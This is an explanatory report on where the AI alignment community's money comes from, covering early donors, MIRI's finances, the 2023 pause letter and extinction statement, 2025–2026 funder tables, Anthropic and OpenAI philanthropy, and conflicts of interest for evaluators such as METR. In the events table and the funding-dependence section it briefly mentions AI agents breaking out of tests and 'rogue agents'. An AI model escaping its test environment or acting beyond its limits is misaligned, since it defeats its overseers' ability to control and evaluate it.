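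Open Philanthropy's first AI grant added $1,186,000 to the same programme that summer. Nearly 300 teams had applied for about $6 million of Musk's money, and Open Philanthropy decided that too many good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. The programme funded 37 projects, including one at MIRI and others on autonomous weapons and the economic effects of AI. FHI and CSER received £1 million between them, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015).

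Open Philanthropy is the early donor that publicity might most plausibly have influenced. It named AI risk a priority in March 2015, two months after the conference and Musk's announcement. But it explained the grant mostly by the quality of the applications and the value of drawing academics into a new field. It also listed increased attention as a danger, because attention might lead to counterproductive regulation. Given that concern, publicity is unlikely to have motivated the grant, though the conference probably made the opportunity easier to see.

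### The cryptocurrency windfall

The largest early gift had little to do with news about AI. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, had visited FHI in the 2010s and donated to MIRI in 2017. In 2021 he gave the Future of Life Institute Shiba Inu coins worth about $665 million on paper. The creators of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, had sent him the coins unasked. Buterin expected the institute to get $10 million to $25 million for them, but it sold them for roughly $500 million, according to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI* (2026).

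The Future of Life Institute became rich more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Its money came from Buterin, who already believed in the cause and donated a joke cryptocurrency that had risen in price. Neither AI companies' statements nor their shares produced the money.

MIRI also received a windfall that year. Its *Transparency and Financials* lists an anonymous Ethereum investor, who gave in 2018 and 2021, first among its major donors. The filings show that MIRI's income has been irregular.

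| Year | Contributions to MIRI | MIRI's expenses | Events that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $0.76 million | $0.64 million | DeepMind founded |
| 2014 | $1.24 million | $0.95 million | *Superintelligence* published |
| 2015 | $1.58 million | $1.65 million | Musk's gift; OpenAI founded |
| 2017 | $5.85 million | $2.12 million | Cryptocurrency boom; $3.75 million grant from Open Philanthropy |
| 2020 | $7.63 million | $7.72 million | $7.7 million two-year grant from Open Philanthropy |
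| 2021 | $25.77 million | $6.81 million | Large cryptocurrency gifts; Anthropic founded |
| 2022 | $1.60 million | $5.33 million | ChatGPT released in November |
| 2023 | $1.20 million | $6.88 million | Pause letter and extinction statement |
| 2024 | $0.60 million | $6.51 million | MIRI puts policy and communications first |

From 2010 to 2024, donors gave MIRI about $61.6 million, 42% of it in 2021. Contributions in 2023, when the risk of extinction from AI was widely covered in the news, were the lowest since 2012, and those in 2024 were the lowest of the whole period. MIRI makes some of the most alarming claims in the field, so if the fundraising argument were right, we would expect the opposite.

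MIRI's income may have fallen partly because it was living on an earlier windfall and had less reason to ask for money. At the end of 2024 it said that it had just over two years of reserves and did not urgently need more (MIRI, 2024). It was also unsure how willing donors would be to pay for its new strategy. Its low income therefore does not prove that the headlines failed to make anyone more willing to give, but it does show that the publicity did not bring MIRI a large amount in unsolicited donations.

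### How worried people helped to start the AI companies

For most of the period before 2022, the alignment community's influence on AI companies is easier to document than the reverse, though critics tend to describe the companies as influencing the community.

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, said in a 2011 interview on LessWrong, the forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays, that AI was his greatest worry for the century. He and Hassabis had met Thiel through the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's annual conference. Thiel became DeepMind's first large investor, and Tallinn also invested. In January 2011 Hassabis presented at FHI's first conference devoted to AI, where Bostrom's colleagues also circulated an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*.

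OpenAI's founders said they wanted to make advanced AI safe and share its benefits widely. Ough notes that Altman had called *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on AI risk. Musk helped start the company in December 2015, eleven months after his gift to the Future of Life Institute. Altman wrote on Twitter in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He also thought Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up general AI, which Yudkowsky did not want. Altman was probably teasing, so "more than anyone else" may be an exaggeration, but Thiel's investment in DeepMind supports the claim about funding.

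In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, about 25 times its grant to the Future of Life Institute. Open Philanthropy made the grant to gain influence over how OpenAI handled safety, so Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI was still a nonprofit without a commercial product. The money went from the alignment community's main funder to an AI company, the reverse of the wealth route.

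The funders and AI developers also had personal ties. Dario Amodei had helped review the 2015 applications as a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. By 2017 he worked at OpenAI while still advising the funder, and Karnofsky was engaged to his sister Daniela, which Open Philanthropy disclosed when it announced the grant. The Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led its first investment round, of $124 million, and Moskovitz also invested.

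Researchers moved along the same path. Jan Leike worked at FHI before leading alignment research at OpenAI and then joining Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who appears as an employee in MIRI's filings for 2020 to 2022, also went to Anthropic. Funders and researchers in this circle could ask company leaders what they thought about extinction instead of reading about it in the newspaper. That makes public warnings a weaker explanation for the early donations. The companies may also have influenced donors in private, which a study of news coverage would not detect.

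### The pause letter, March 2023

The Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter asked all AI developers to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if developers refused. By then the institute could draw on Buterin's gift. Musk, its first large donor, signed the letter.

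Other signatories of the letter included Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. Mostaque said he did not agree with everything in the letter and doubted that a six-month pause was the best idea. The psychologist Gary Marcus signed because of nearer-term risks such as AI-generated propaganda. Musk, who had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month, predicted that the leading developers would ignore the request.

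Some of the sharpest criticism came from Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who objected to the letter's use of their well-known paper on the dangers of large language models. Mitchell said that the letter asserted priorities and "a narrative on AI that benefits the supporters of FLI" (the Future of Life Institute). She was accusing a nonprofit and its donors of serving themselves, and Musk's new company gives that accusation some support. But that is different from accusing the leading AI companies of being behind the letter, which asked them to stop their most valuable work.

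### The extinction statement, May 2023

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that the researcher Dan Hendrycks co-founded in 2022, organised the second statement. Open Philanthropy had given the center about $5 million in its first year. The statement was a single 22-word sentence that placed the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war" and did not ask anyone to stop doing anything.

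More than 350 people signed the statement at first. Unlike the pause letter, it had the support of the leaders of the three top companies: Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, also signed, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Hendrycks, quoted in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, called it a "coming out" for some industry leaders and said many people in the field had been voicing these concerns only in private.

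Critics responded the same day. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Popular Science that the statement was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" and distracted from exploited labour and stolen data. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signatories to someone shouting "hold me back!" before a fight he doesn't intend to start. He later added that most of the signatories meant well.

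Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) collected further objections. Natasha Lomas of TechCrunch observed that executives were willing to warn jointly about extinction but reluctant to discuss the harm their tools were already doing. She added that the statement did not call for a pause, which might have ended OpenAI's lead. The writer Robert Bateman recalled that a few weeks earlier Altman had talked about leaving the European market over proposed rules on training data.

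Lomas's comparison of the two texts is the strongest of these points. Leaders who had declined to sign the request for a six-month pause, which would have required a sacrifice, signed a sentence about extinction that committed them to nothing. They may have been sincere, since a person can fear extinction and still think a six-month pause pointless. But the signatures alone are weak evidence of how much the executives were willing to give up.

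Two campaign groups started in the same year. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI, a volunteer movement that protested outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels a few days before the executives' joint extinction statement appeared. Andrea Miotti, who had worked on policy at Conjecture, founded ControlAI in London. The idea that public alarm creates new organisations fits these groups better than it fits MIRI or FHI. But PauseAI existed before the executives' statement, so the statement cannot have caused it. The release of GPT-4 and the pause letter are more likely causes.

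### What the dates can prove

The chronology shows that AI companies did not invent the argument for AI risk, which first reached the public without much help from executives. Katja Grace recalls in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* that she led a 2016 survey of AI researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. One ranking listed the resulting paper as the sixteenth most discussed of 2017.

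The companies' origins may also explain why some warn about AI risk and others do not. People who worried about AI helped found or fund the companies that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei run. Meta, whose leaders mostly dismissed the danger, has no such origin. A commenter on Grace's post offers another explanation that fits the same facts: people who expect AI to be enormously important are more likely to start AI companies, and once they promise superintelligence they can hardly avoid talking about its risks.

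The companies may still have widened the argument's audience since then. The executives' signatures made the extinction statement a bigger story, and the *New York Times* attributed the warning to "industry leaders" in its headline, although a nonprofit had written the statement and gathered the signatures.

MIRI's decisions are better evidence of an effect than the headline. In 2023 it began to prioritize policy and public communication over technical research, which had been its focus for a decade. MIRI explained that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed its staff more than some of them expected, that technical work looked unlikely to succeed in time, and that the public had been surprisingly receptive, with an article by Yudkowsky becoming *TIME*'s most-read page for a week. It also thought more people now took extinction seriously, and credited this to public statements by Hinton and Bengio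 and to the sentence signed by the three chief executives. One employee, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed in a footnote, arguing that research remained MIRI's greater advantage.

At least one alignment organisation, MIRI, changed its priorities partly because of a warning that company leaders had signed. It had other reasons too, and the companies' products may have mattered more than their leaders' signatures. MIRI made the change in a year when donations to it fell, so company statements can influence what the community does without first bringing it money.

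## Grant records: where the alignment community's money comes from

Coefficient Giving provided about 72% of the money that the alignment community's main funders gave away in 2025. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for people seeking grants or jobs in the field, lists thirteen funders that together gave roughly $566 million that year, including $409 million from Coefficient. They expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, including $1 billion from Coefficient, or about 54%.

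Company warnings could have brought in most of the field's money only by influencing Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who supply most of Coefficient's funds, or the staff who advise them, and not just by frightening the general public.

### The main funders

Sorted by how the donors got rich, the list looks like this.

| Source of wealth | Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
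| Fortunes made elsewhere | Coefficient Giving (Facebook) | $409 million | $1 billion |
| Fortunes made elsewhere | Survival and Flourishing Fund (Skype, and Facebook since 2026) | $35 million | $64 million |
| Fortunes made elsewhere | Schmidt Sciences (Google) | $10 million | $20 million |
| Fortunes made elsewhere | GTR AI Safety Fund (technology investing) | Not listed | About $10 million |
| Shares in AI companies | OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
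| Pooled, mixed or unclear | Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Pooled, mixed or unclear | Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Pooled, mixed or unclear | Astralis Foundation | Not listed | $100 million |
| Pooled, mixed or unclear | Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
| Pooled, mixed or unclear | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15 million | $40 million |
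| Pooled, mixed or unclear | BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11 million |
| Pooled, mixed or unclear | Manifund | $6 million | $8 million |
| Pooled, mixed or unclear | Transformative AI Fund | $1.2 million | $4 million |

Donors who made their fortunes outside AI companies provided about 80% of the 2025 total and should provide about 59% of the 2026 total. The OpenAI Foundation, the only funder on the list whose wealth clearly comes from shares in an AI company, should go from nothing in 2025 to about 13% in 2026. None of the thirteen funders is a company giving from its own budget.

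Several rows share the same few donors. Jaan Tallinn started the Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving, and in 2026 Moskovitz joined him, funding $29 million of the $63 million recommended in the fund's main round. Both men also give through Lightcone Commons, a new scheme in which one panel of evaluators advises several donors.

The "fortunes made elsewhere" are not entirely separate from AI. Facebook and Google made their founders and managers rich long before chatbots, but Google and Meta, which owns Facebook, now compete with OpenAI, so the value of any shares that Moskovitz or Eric Schmidt still hold depends partly on AI. Moskovitz and Tallinn also invested early in Anthropic.

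### Why the totals are rough

Manifund describes many of its numbers as best guesses. Some money appears twice because funders give to each other. For example, Coefficient granted BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes grants of its own. The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026, put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons. Manifund thinks this double counting does not substantially change the picture, and it is probably right because the amounts are small.

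Unpublished grants matter more. Coefficient's public database leaves out $160 million for an organisation called Resolution, more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. These grants and the $287 million that the database shows for 2026 total about $527 million, a little over half of the expected $1 billion. Coefficient may have made other grants without publishing them, or may still have been deciding on more in November.

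Some of the money is also for other causes. Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general. Its $409 million for 2025 combines $324 million from a fund for AI with $85 million from a broader fund for global catastrophes. Coefficient has said it committed $351 million that year to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. Using that figure instead of $409 million lowers its share of the 2025 total only to 69%.

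The forecasts for other funders are weaker. Longview, which mainly advises rich donors, removed its $200 million target from its website. Macroscopic's "up to" $100 million also has to cover animal welfare and work on democracy. Astralis plans to "mobilize" $100 million in 2026, but doesn't aim to make $100 million in grants until 2027. The $1.85 billion figure therefore probably overstates how much money will reach AI work within the year, though counting unpublished grants would raise it.

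The list also omits some funders, such as the Future of Life Institute, which gave $7.1 million in 2025. A larger Manifund database tracks $3.5 billion from more than 800 funders, with grants going back to 2007. Neither source includes the salaries that AI companies pay their own safety researchers, which are one of the most direct forms of the wealth route.

### Moskovitz and Tuna's stake in Anthropic

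In September 2026 the commentator Kevin Bass published what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances and demanded a congressional investigation. Bass (2026) claimed that Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna do most of their giving, held more than $7.7 billion in Anthropic stock. He wrote that the stock had been worth $500 million about sixteen months earlier and now made up most of the foundation's portfolio.

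The couple owned a large stake in Anthropic. On the day the company listed, the *New York Times* reported that the stake would be worth billions of dollars, and that they had moved it into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, according to the passage quoted by Jacobine (2026) in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. Good Ventures is an obvious candidate, but the couple have not confirmed it.

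Neither the tax filings nor the spokesman confirms Bass's figures of $500 million and $7.7 billion. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* reports total assets of $7.94 billion in June 2024, before the transfer, but does not list individual holdings. Bass may be right, but both figures are his own calculation.

Good Ventures could easily have afforded its earlier grants to the alignment community without the stake that the couple gave away in 2025. Its filings show that it had received about $6.1 billion in contributions by June 2024 and paid out $377 million for charitable purposes in its last reported year. At that rate, its assets would have lasted about two decades, even without investment returns.

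Its present spending is harder to separate from Anthropic. Coefficient expects to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes, about half of it for global health. If Good Ventures paid for everything, that rate would use up $7.94 billion in four years. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* says Good Ventures is "eager to accelerate their giving". A couple whose Anthropic shares had multiplied in value could afford to give faster, so Anthropic's rise may well have increased the field's funding already. They might also have decided to spend their Facebook money faster because they think AI is advancing quickly.

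### What Anthropic's founders and employees have promised

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and the value of that pledge has grown with the company's valuation. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the pledge at $37.8 billion in March 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion. By the November listing, the pledge was worth $112 billion, though its value could shrink just as fast. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, has said that the pledge of his wife, Daniela Amodei, is not legally binding.

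The founders have not promised the money to alignment research. Pollard, citing the US Treasury Secretary, reported that at least one of them will soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children.

In February 2026, before the listing, Anthropic gave current and former staff a first chance to sell shares, up to $6 billion in total. The company has also encouraged giving for years, matching some early employees' donations three to one, and says roughly half of its staff take part in matching, according to Olson. Some of that money may already have reached alignment nonprofits. But because many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, the listing cannot explain the field's income in 2025 and can explain little of it in 2026.

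Nan Ransohoff, an executive at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together had about $370 billion to give away. If they gave away 10% a year, or $37 billion, and 5% of that went to the field, it would receive $1.85 billion a year, as much as all thirteen funders on Manifund's list together expect to give in 2026. Berger told Smith that he had "basically no idea" how much of the money Coefficient would handle, because Anthropic's donors are separate individuals.

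Anthropic has separately promised 5% of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund. At the listing price, those shares would be worth about $75 billion. The fund will be a wholly owned subsidiary, and Anthropic says it will not use the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. In October the plan still needed stockholders' approval, and Anthropic had not said when they would vote or who would govern the fund, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 5% Fund Is Subject to Stockholder Approval* (2026), an article on a machine-run news site. Anthropic has not set aside any part of the fund for outside alignment research.

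### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that holds 26% of OpenAI and can appoint the company's board. Olson put the stake at about $130 billion in October. Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, runs its programme on "AI resilience", which covers the safety of AI models as well as biological threats, cyberattacks and AI's effects on young people.

In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants, but by November it had not published a list of them. Manifund estimates the year's total at $250 million, assuming more grants will follow, and only part of that would go to alignment in the usual sense. Without the $250 million, Coefficient's share of all 2026 funding would be 62%.

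The foundation's money is the simplest example of the wealth route. It depends on OpenAI's value and on what a few people at the foundation decide. A headline about extinction might influence those people, but they already know far more about OpenAI's models than newspaper readers do.

### Grants from company budgets

AI companies have given little to outside alignment researchers from their own budgets. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, set up an AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with a little over $10 million. Coefficient's grant to Resolution alone was about sixteen times as large. The fund gave out most of its money in 2024 and 2025, announced its last grantees in December 2025, and now seems to be winding down.

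Companies also contribute to joint funding schemes. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division back the Alignment Project, a pool of more than £27 million that the UK AI Security Institute runs. Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund support it too. The institute has not published how much each gave, so outsiders can't work out the companies' share.

The largest recent pledge came in October 2026, when Nvidia committed computing power that it valued at $250 million, over five years, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Researchers can use it to run experiments but not to pay salaries.

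Anthropic has given more to politics. It gave $20 million, about twice the Frontier Model Forum's whole fund, to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety regulation. For critics who suspect Anthropic of buying influence, this donation is better evidence than any alignment grant from company budgets.

### Promises, approvals and payments

Reports about AI philanthropy often put pledges and payments side by side, though the gap between them can be very large.

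| Money | Amount | Stage reached by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic founders' pledge | $112 billion at the listing price | Promised |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | About $75 billion at the listing price | Announced in October, subject to stockholders' approval |
| OpenAI Foundation, all programmes | $815 million | Announced in seven commitments |
| OpenAI Foundation, all programmes | More than $750 million | Approved in grant agreements |
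| OpenAI Foundation, all programmes | Nearly $200 million | Paid |
| Frontier Model Forum's fund | More than $10 million | Mostly paid |

The three OpenAI figures overlap, so adding them together would count some money twice. The foundation's goal of $1 billion in a year counts grant agreements it has approved, whether or not it has paid the money. Anthropic records a cost for charitable giving before charities receive much. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the financial figures the company gave prospective investors included a large non-cash expense for this giving.

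The alignment community has reason to be cautious about promised funding. Nonprofits that had counted on grants promised by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried through his Future Fund suffered when his exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of another cryptocurrency entrepreneur, Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund found no sign that this had happened. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

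### Do evaluators and advocates depend on Anthropic's share price?

Bass says that AI companies' public warnings do shape the alignment community's funding and attention, and that this creates a loop. In his account, Anthropic's shares enrich Good Ventures, which pays for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and for the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI. Those organisations, he says, spread fear of AI, which makes Anthropic's models look powerful and regulation more likely, and the shares rise again. METR has become an important case because in October 2026 Anthropic gave one of METR's teams employee-like access to assess the company's risks.

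METR says on its donation page that it cannot accept gifts made by employees of leading AI companies or at their direction, so Bass's claim that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" is wrong in the literal sense. The rule used to be looser. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and provided less than half of its funding. METR does accept free access to companies' models, which it needs for its work.

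The ban would not stop money from an outside investor such as Moskovitz, and it might not stop employees' money that arrives through a pooled fund whose staff choose the recipients. So METR could depend indirectly on Anthropic's value. Bass's post gives no figure for what METR receives from Good Ventures, so there is no way to judge how much a fall in Anthropic's shares would hurt METR.

The connection is easier to establish for the Tarbell Center, which publishes Transformer. Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its primary funder. Tarbell refuses donations from leading AI companies and their employees, but if Coefficient's money comes partly from Anthropic shares, so does some of Transformer's. Redwood Research is in the same position.

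Bass's claim that these organisations would be "crippled or die" without Anthropic looks exaggerated even on his own numbers. Suppose he is right about the $7.7 billion, and Good Ventures holds it on top of the $7.94 billion it had in 2024. Anthropic would then make up about 49% of the foundation's assets. If the share price halved, the foundation would lose about a quarter of its wealth. If Anthropic went bankrupt, the foundation would have roughly what it had in mid-2024, when it was already the field's main source of money. These figures ignore what the foundation has spent since then and any change in its other investments.

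The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* is more careful. It accepts that Coefficient's money came overwhelmingly from Facebook, but predicts that most new money will come from shares in the companies that nonprofits examine. Outside scrutiny would then become "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", and its budget would shrink in a crash, just as the case for it grew stronger. The funding prediction is sound if the pledges turn into grants. The claim that a crash would strengthen the case for scrutiny is more doubtful, because the companies would also have less to spend on new models.

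Two of the biggest donors have supported slowing or restricting AI, even though this could hurt the Anthropic share price they depend on. As Anthropic listed, Moskovitz said that it and its competitors "should slow down and stop racing". Tallinn, another early investor, says his funding priorities include speed limits for AI, liability laws and off-switches. Investors who wanted only to protect their shares would probably not pay people to campaign for these measures.

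Donors can also influence a field more quietly, by preferring groups that do not threaten their income. Transformer expects Anthropic employees to give generously to evaluators and alignment researchers, and little to PauseAI or MIRI. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of not funding her group because it serves Anthropic's interests. But Coefficient's staff could also believe that protests do not work, and a lack of grants to PauseAI would fit either explanation.

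Comparing donors who hold Anthropic shares with equally worried donors who don't would tell us more about Elmore's suspicion. It would be real evidence for her view if the shareholders avoid groups that want binding limits on AI while the others fund them. Tallinn is a counterexample, but he is one donor, and employees whose shares are most of their wealth may behave differently.

Paying for evaluations creates a more direct conflict of interest than philanthropy does. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is a huge firm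 with many other clients, but its evaluators' work for Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic keeps paying.

Other critics focus less on money. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, partly because METR has too few staff and because Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that its office building also hosts some of those employees. No policy on donations can fix these problems, which would remain even if Anthropic's shares became worthless.

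### Policies meant to keep funders independent

Coefficient announced a policy on 22 October 2026 that addresses part of Bass's complaint. Coefficient sometimes invests in for-profit companies working on AI or biosecurity. By default, it and Good Ventures will now donate their shares in those companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bed nets. Coefficient's stated reason is that its funding of AI policy should not depend on the fortunes of companies which that policy would affect. The malaria charity gains if the shares rise, but it has no role in overseeing AI.

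As Manifund describes it, the policy covers investments that Coefficient and Good Ventures make. It does not obviously cover the Anthropic stake, because Moskovitz and Tuna made that investment themselves and later moved it to a nonprofit they have not named. It also does not stop Coefficient from taking donations that come from other people's Anthropic shares. The policy allows exceptions because it applies only "by default".

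The policy therefore deals with a conflict that could become serious, since Coefficient expects to donate hundreds of millions of dollars in shares before the end of 2027. It does little about the conflict critics complain about now. Moskovitz and Tuna could do more by naming the nonprofit that holds their Anthropic shares and saying who decides when to sell them.

The donated shares are also separate from a cash grant to the same charity. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving (2026) announced $212 million from Good Ventures for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, with another $64 million from the charity evaluator GiveWell. Readers could easily mistake that grant for proceeds from AI shares.

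Astralis has gone further, taking no money from major AI companies or their employees, or from governments or political parties active in AI policy. More than a dozen donors in several countries fund it, and none dominates. If it reaches $100 million in 2026, it will show that a sizeable funder can do without company money, though it would still account for only about 5% of the expected total. Manifund's description of the policy does not mention outside investors in AI companies, so someone in Tallinn's position might still be allowed to give.

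Many recipients have weaker rules or none. In March 2026 Transformer reported that Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, the research nonprofit FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from those companies' employees. They will need one before spring 2027, when the employees can start giving away their shares on a large scale.

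### What donors' motives would have to explain

Grant records show that two funders, Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gave about 78% of the listed money in 2025. Both were funding this work before ChatGPT existed, so company warnings cannot have introduced them to the subject. The warnings could still have persuaded them to give more, but the records don't show whether that happened.

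Publicity is unlikely to raise the totals by persuading ordinary readers to donate. Coefficient is looking for donors who can give more than $250,000 a year. Longview's advisory service is for people giving at least $1 million a year, and its private funds are open to those giving over $100,000. Manifund lets people support projects directly, but only about $7 million passed through it in the first ten months of 2026. Small donations could double without visibly changing a total of $1.85 billion. To raise the totals, frightening coverage would have to reach rich people, and some of them prefer to stay anonymous. When Lightcone Commons announced its first round, two unnamed donors had promised at least $5 million between them, and outsiders can't check whether they own AI shares or what persuaded them to give.

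Even when the donor and date of a gift are known, it can be impossible to tell what prompted it. On 14 September 2026 the German technology investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million to AI safety over three to seven years through the GTR AI Safety Fund. He and his sister had co-founded the fund's parent organisation in 2023, and it had supported safety groups ever since. Amodei's essay and Coxon's resignation had made AI risk a major story that month, so the gift may be an example of the speech route. But Beckers could also have been responding to the Hugging Face attack in July or to years of watching AI improve, and the amount and date of his gift would be the same in each case.

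## Events over time: whether donations and attention follow headlines

If warnings bring in money, donations should rise after months of heavy news coverage of warnings. The simplest check is to subtract what donors gave before an event from what they gave after it. Suppose a nonprofit received $100,000 a month before a researcher's famous resignation and $150,000 a month afterwards. The resignation caused the extra $50,000 a month only if donors would otherwise have kept giving $100,000.

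Often they would not have. The change in giving is really a sum:

ΔG = w + p + t

A before-and-after comparison measures only the total *w* + *p* + *t*, where *w* is the effect of the warning, *p* is the effect of what AI systems did around the same time, and *t* is growth that was already under way. Suppose donations rose by $50,000 after an AI accident led an employee to resign with a public warning. If donations were growing by $20,000 anyway, and the accident would have added $25,000 by itself, the warning brought in $5,000, a tenth of the apparent effect.

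Economists often get around this problem by finding a similar group that was not exposed to the event and subtracting that group's change from the change in the exposed group. Every large donor to AI safety was exposed to the major stories, so there is no such comparison group here. Researchers can still break down total donations by donor, or compare years with prominent warnings to years without them.

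Dates can also be misleading. Big funders decide slowly, so a grant announced in October may stem from an application made in April. Americans give heavily in December, before the tax year ends, so donations rise soon after almost any autumn event.

### FTX, ChatGPT and the two statements of 2023

The table lists the main events alongside Manifund's figures for giving by two funds. The last column comes from the Pew Research Center, which asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited.

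| Year | Events | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Long-Term Future Fund | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | FTX collapses; ChatGPT released (both November) | — | About $5–6 million | 38% |
| 2023 | Pause letter (March); extinction statement (May) | $33 million | About $5–6 million | 52% |
| 2024 | Jan Leike resigns from OpenAI (May) | $41 million | About $5–6 million | 51% |
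| 2025 | Paris AI summit (February) | $35 million | $1.2 million | 50% |
| 2026 | AI agents break out of tests (summer); Coxon resigns (September); Anthropic lists (November) | $64 million | Closed in August | — |

Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen days later. By September 2022, his Future Fund had committed about $160 million to causes including pandemic prevention and AI safety. Grantees still waiting for their money lost it. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* notes that researchers usually need funding to continue a project as well as to start one, so losing a promised grant can end work already under way.

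The FTX collapse is the clearest case of a donor's wealth changing the field's income without any message about risk or anyone changing their mind about AI, although that wealth came from cryptocurrency, not an AI company. The collapse also makes it hard to test ChatGPT's effect in the most obvious way, by comparing giving in 2022 and 2023. That comparison mixes the loss of a very large donor with a burst of public interest, so a flat total could hide a real increase among everyone else.

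Pew's figure for public concern about AI rose by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023, a period that includes the release of GPT-4, both statements and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google. It then stayed almost level for two years. Pew asked about AI in general, so some of the newly concerned people were probably thinking of jobs or deepfakes. Google searches for existential risk, by contrast, jumped in the spring of 2023 and fell back later that year.

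The funds followed neither pattern. Survival and Flourishing Fund giving rose by about a quarter in 2024 and fell by about 15% in 2025. Jaan Tallinn was the fund's only funder in those years, so these changes reflect one man's decisions. Longview Philanthropy more than doubled the money it directed to AI safety between 2024 and 2025, to over $60 million. In 2025, politicians at the Paris summit turned away from existential risk. If headlines were the main influence, we would expect the big increase straight after 2023. But Longview's growth could be a late effect of the earlier headlines, because a rich person alarmed in 2023 might need two years to find an adviser and choose causes.

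The Long-Term Future Fund made between 100 and 200 grants a year through 2024 but only 20 in 2025. This drop could mislead someone who doesn't know the fund's history into thinking that interest in AI risk had collapsed. The fund's outgoing managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and projects close to policy. A shortage of donations is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the fund still had about $3.7 million to give away when it closed.

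### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced in seven posts on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that both companies were racing towards AI that improves itself. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. His reason was that researchers who could see the danger kept working because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

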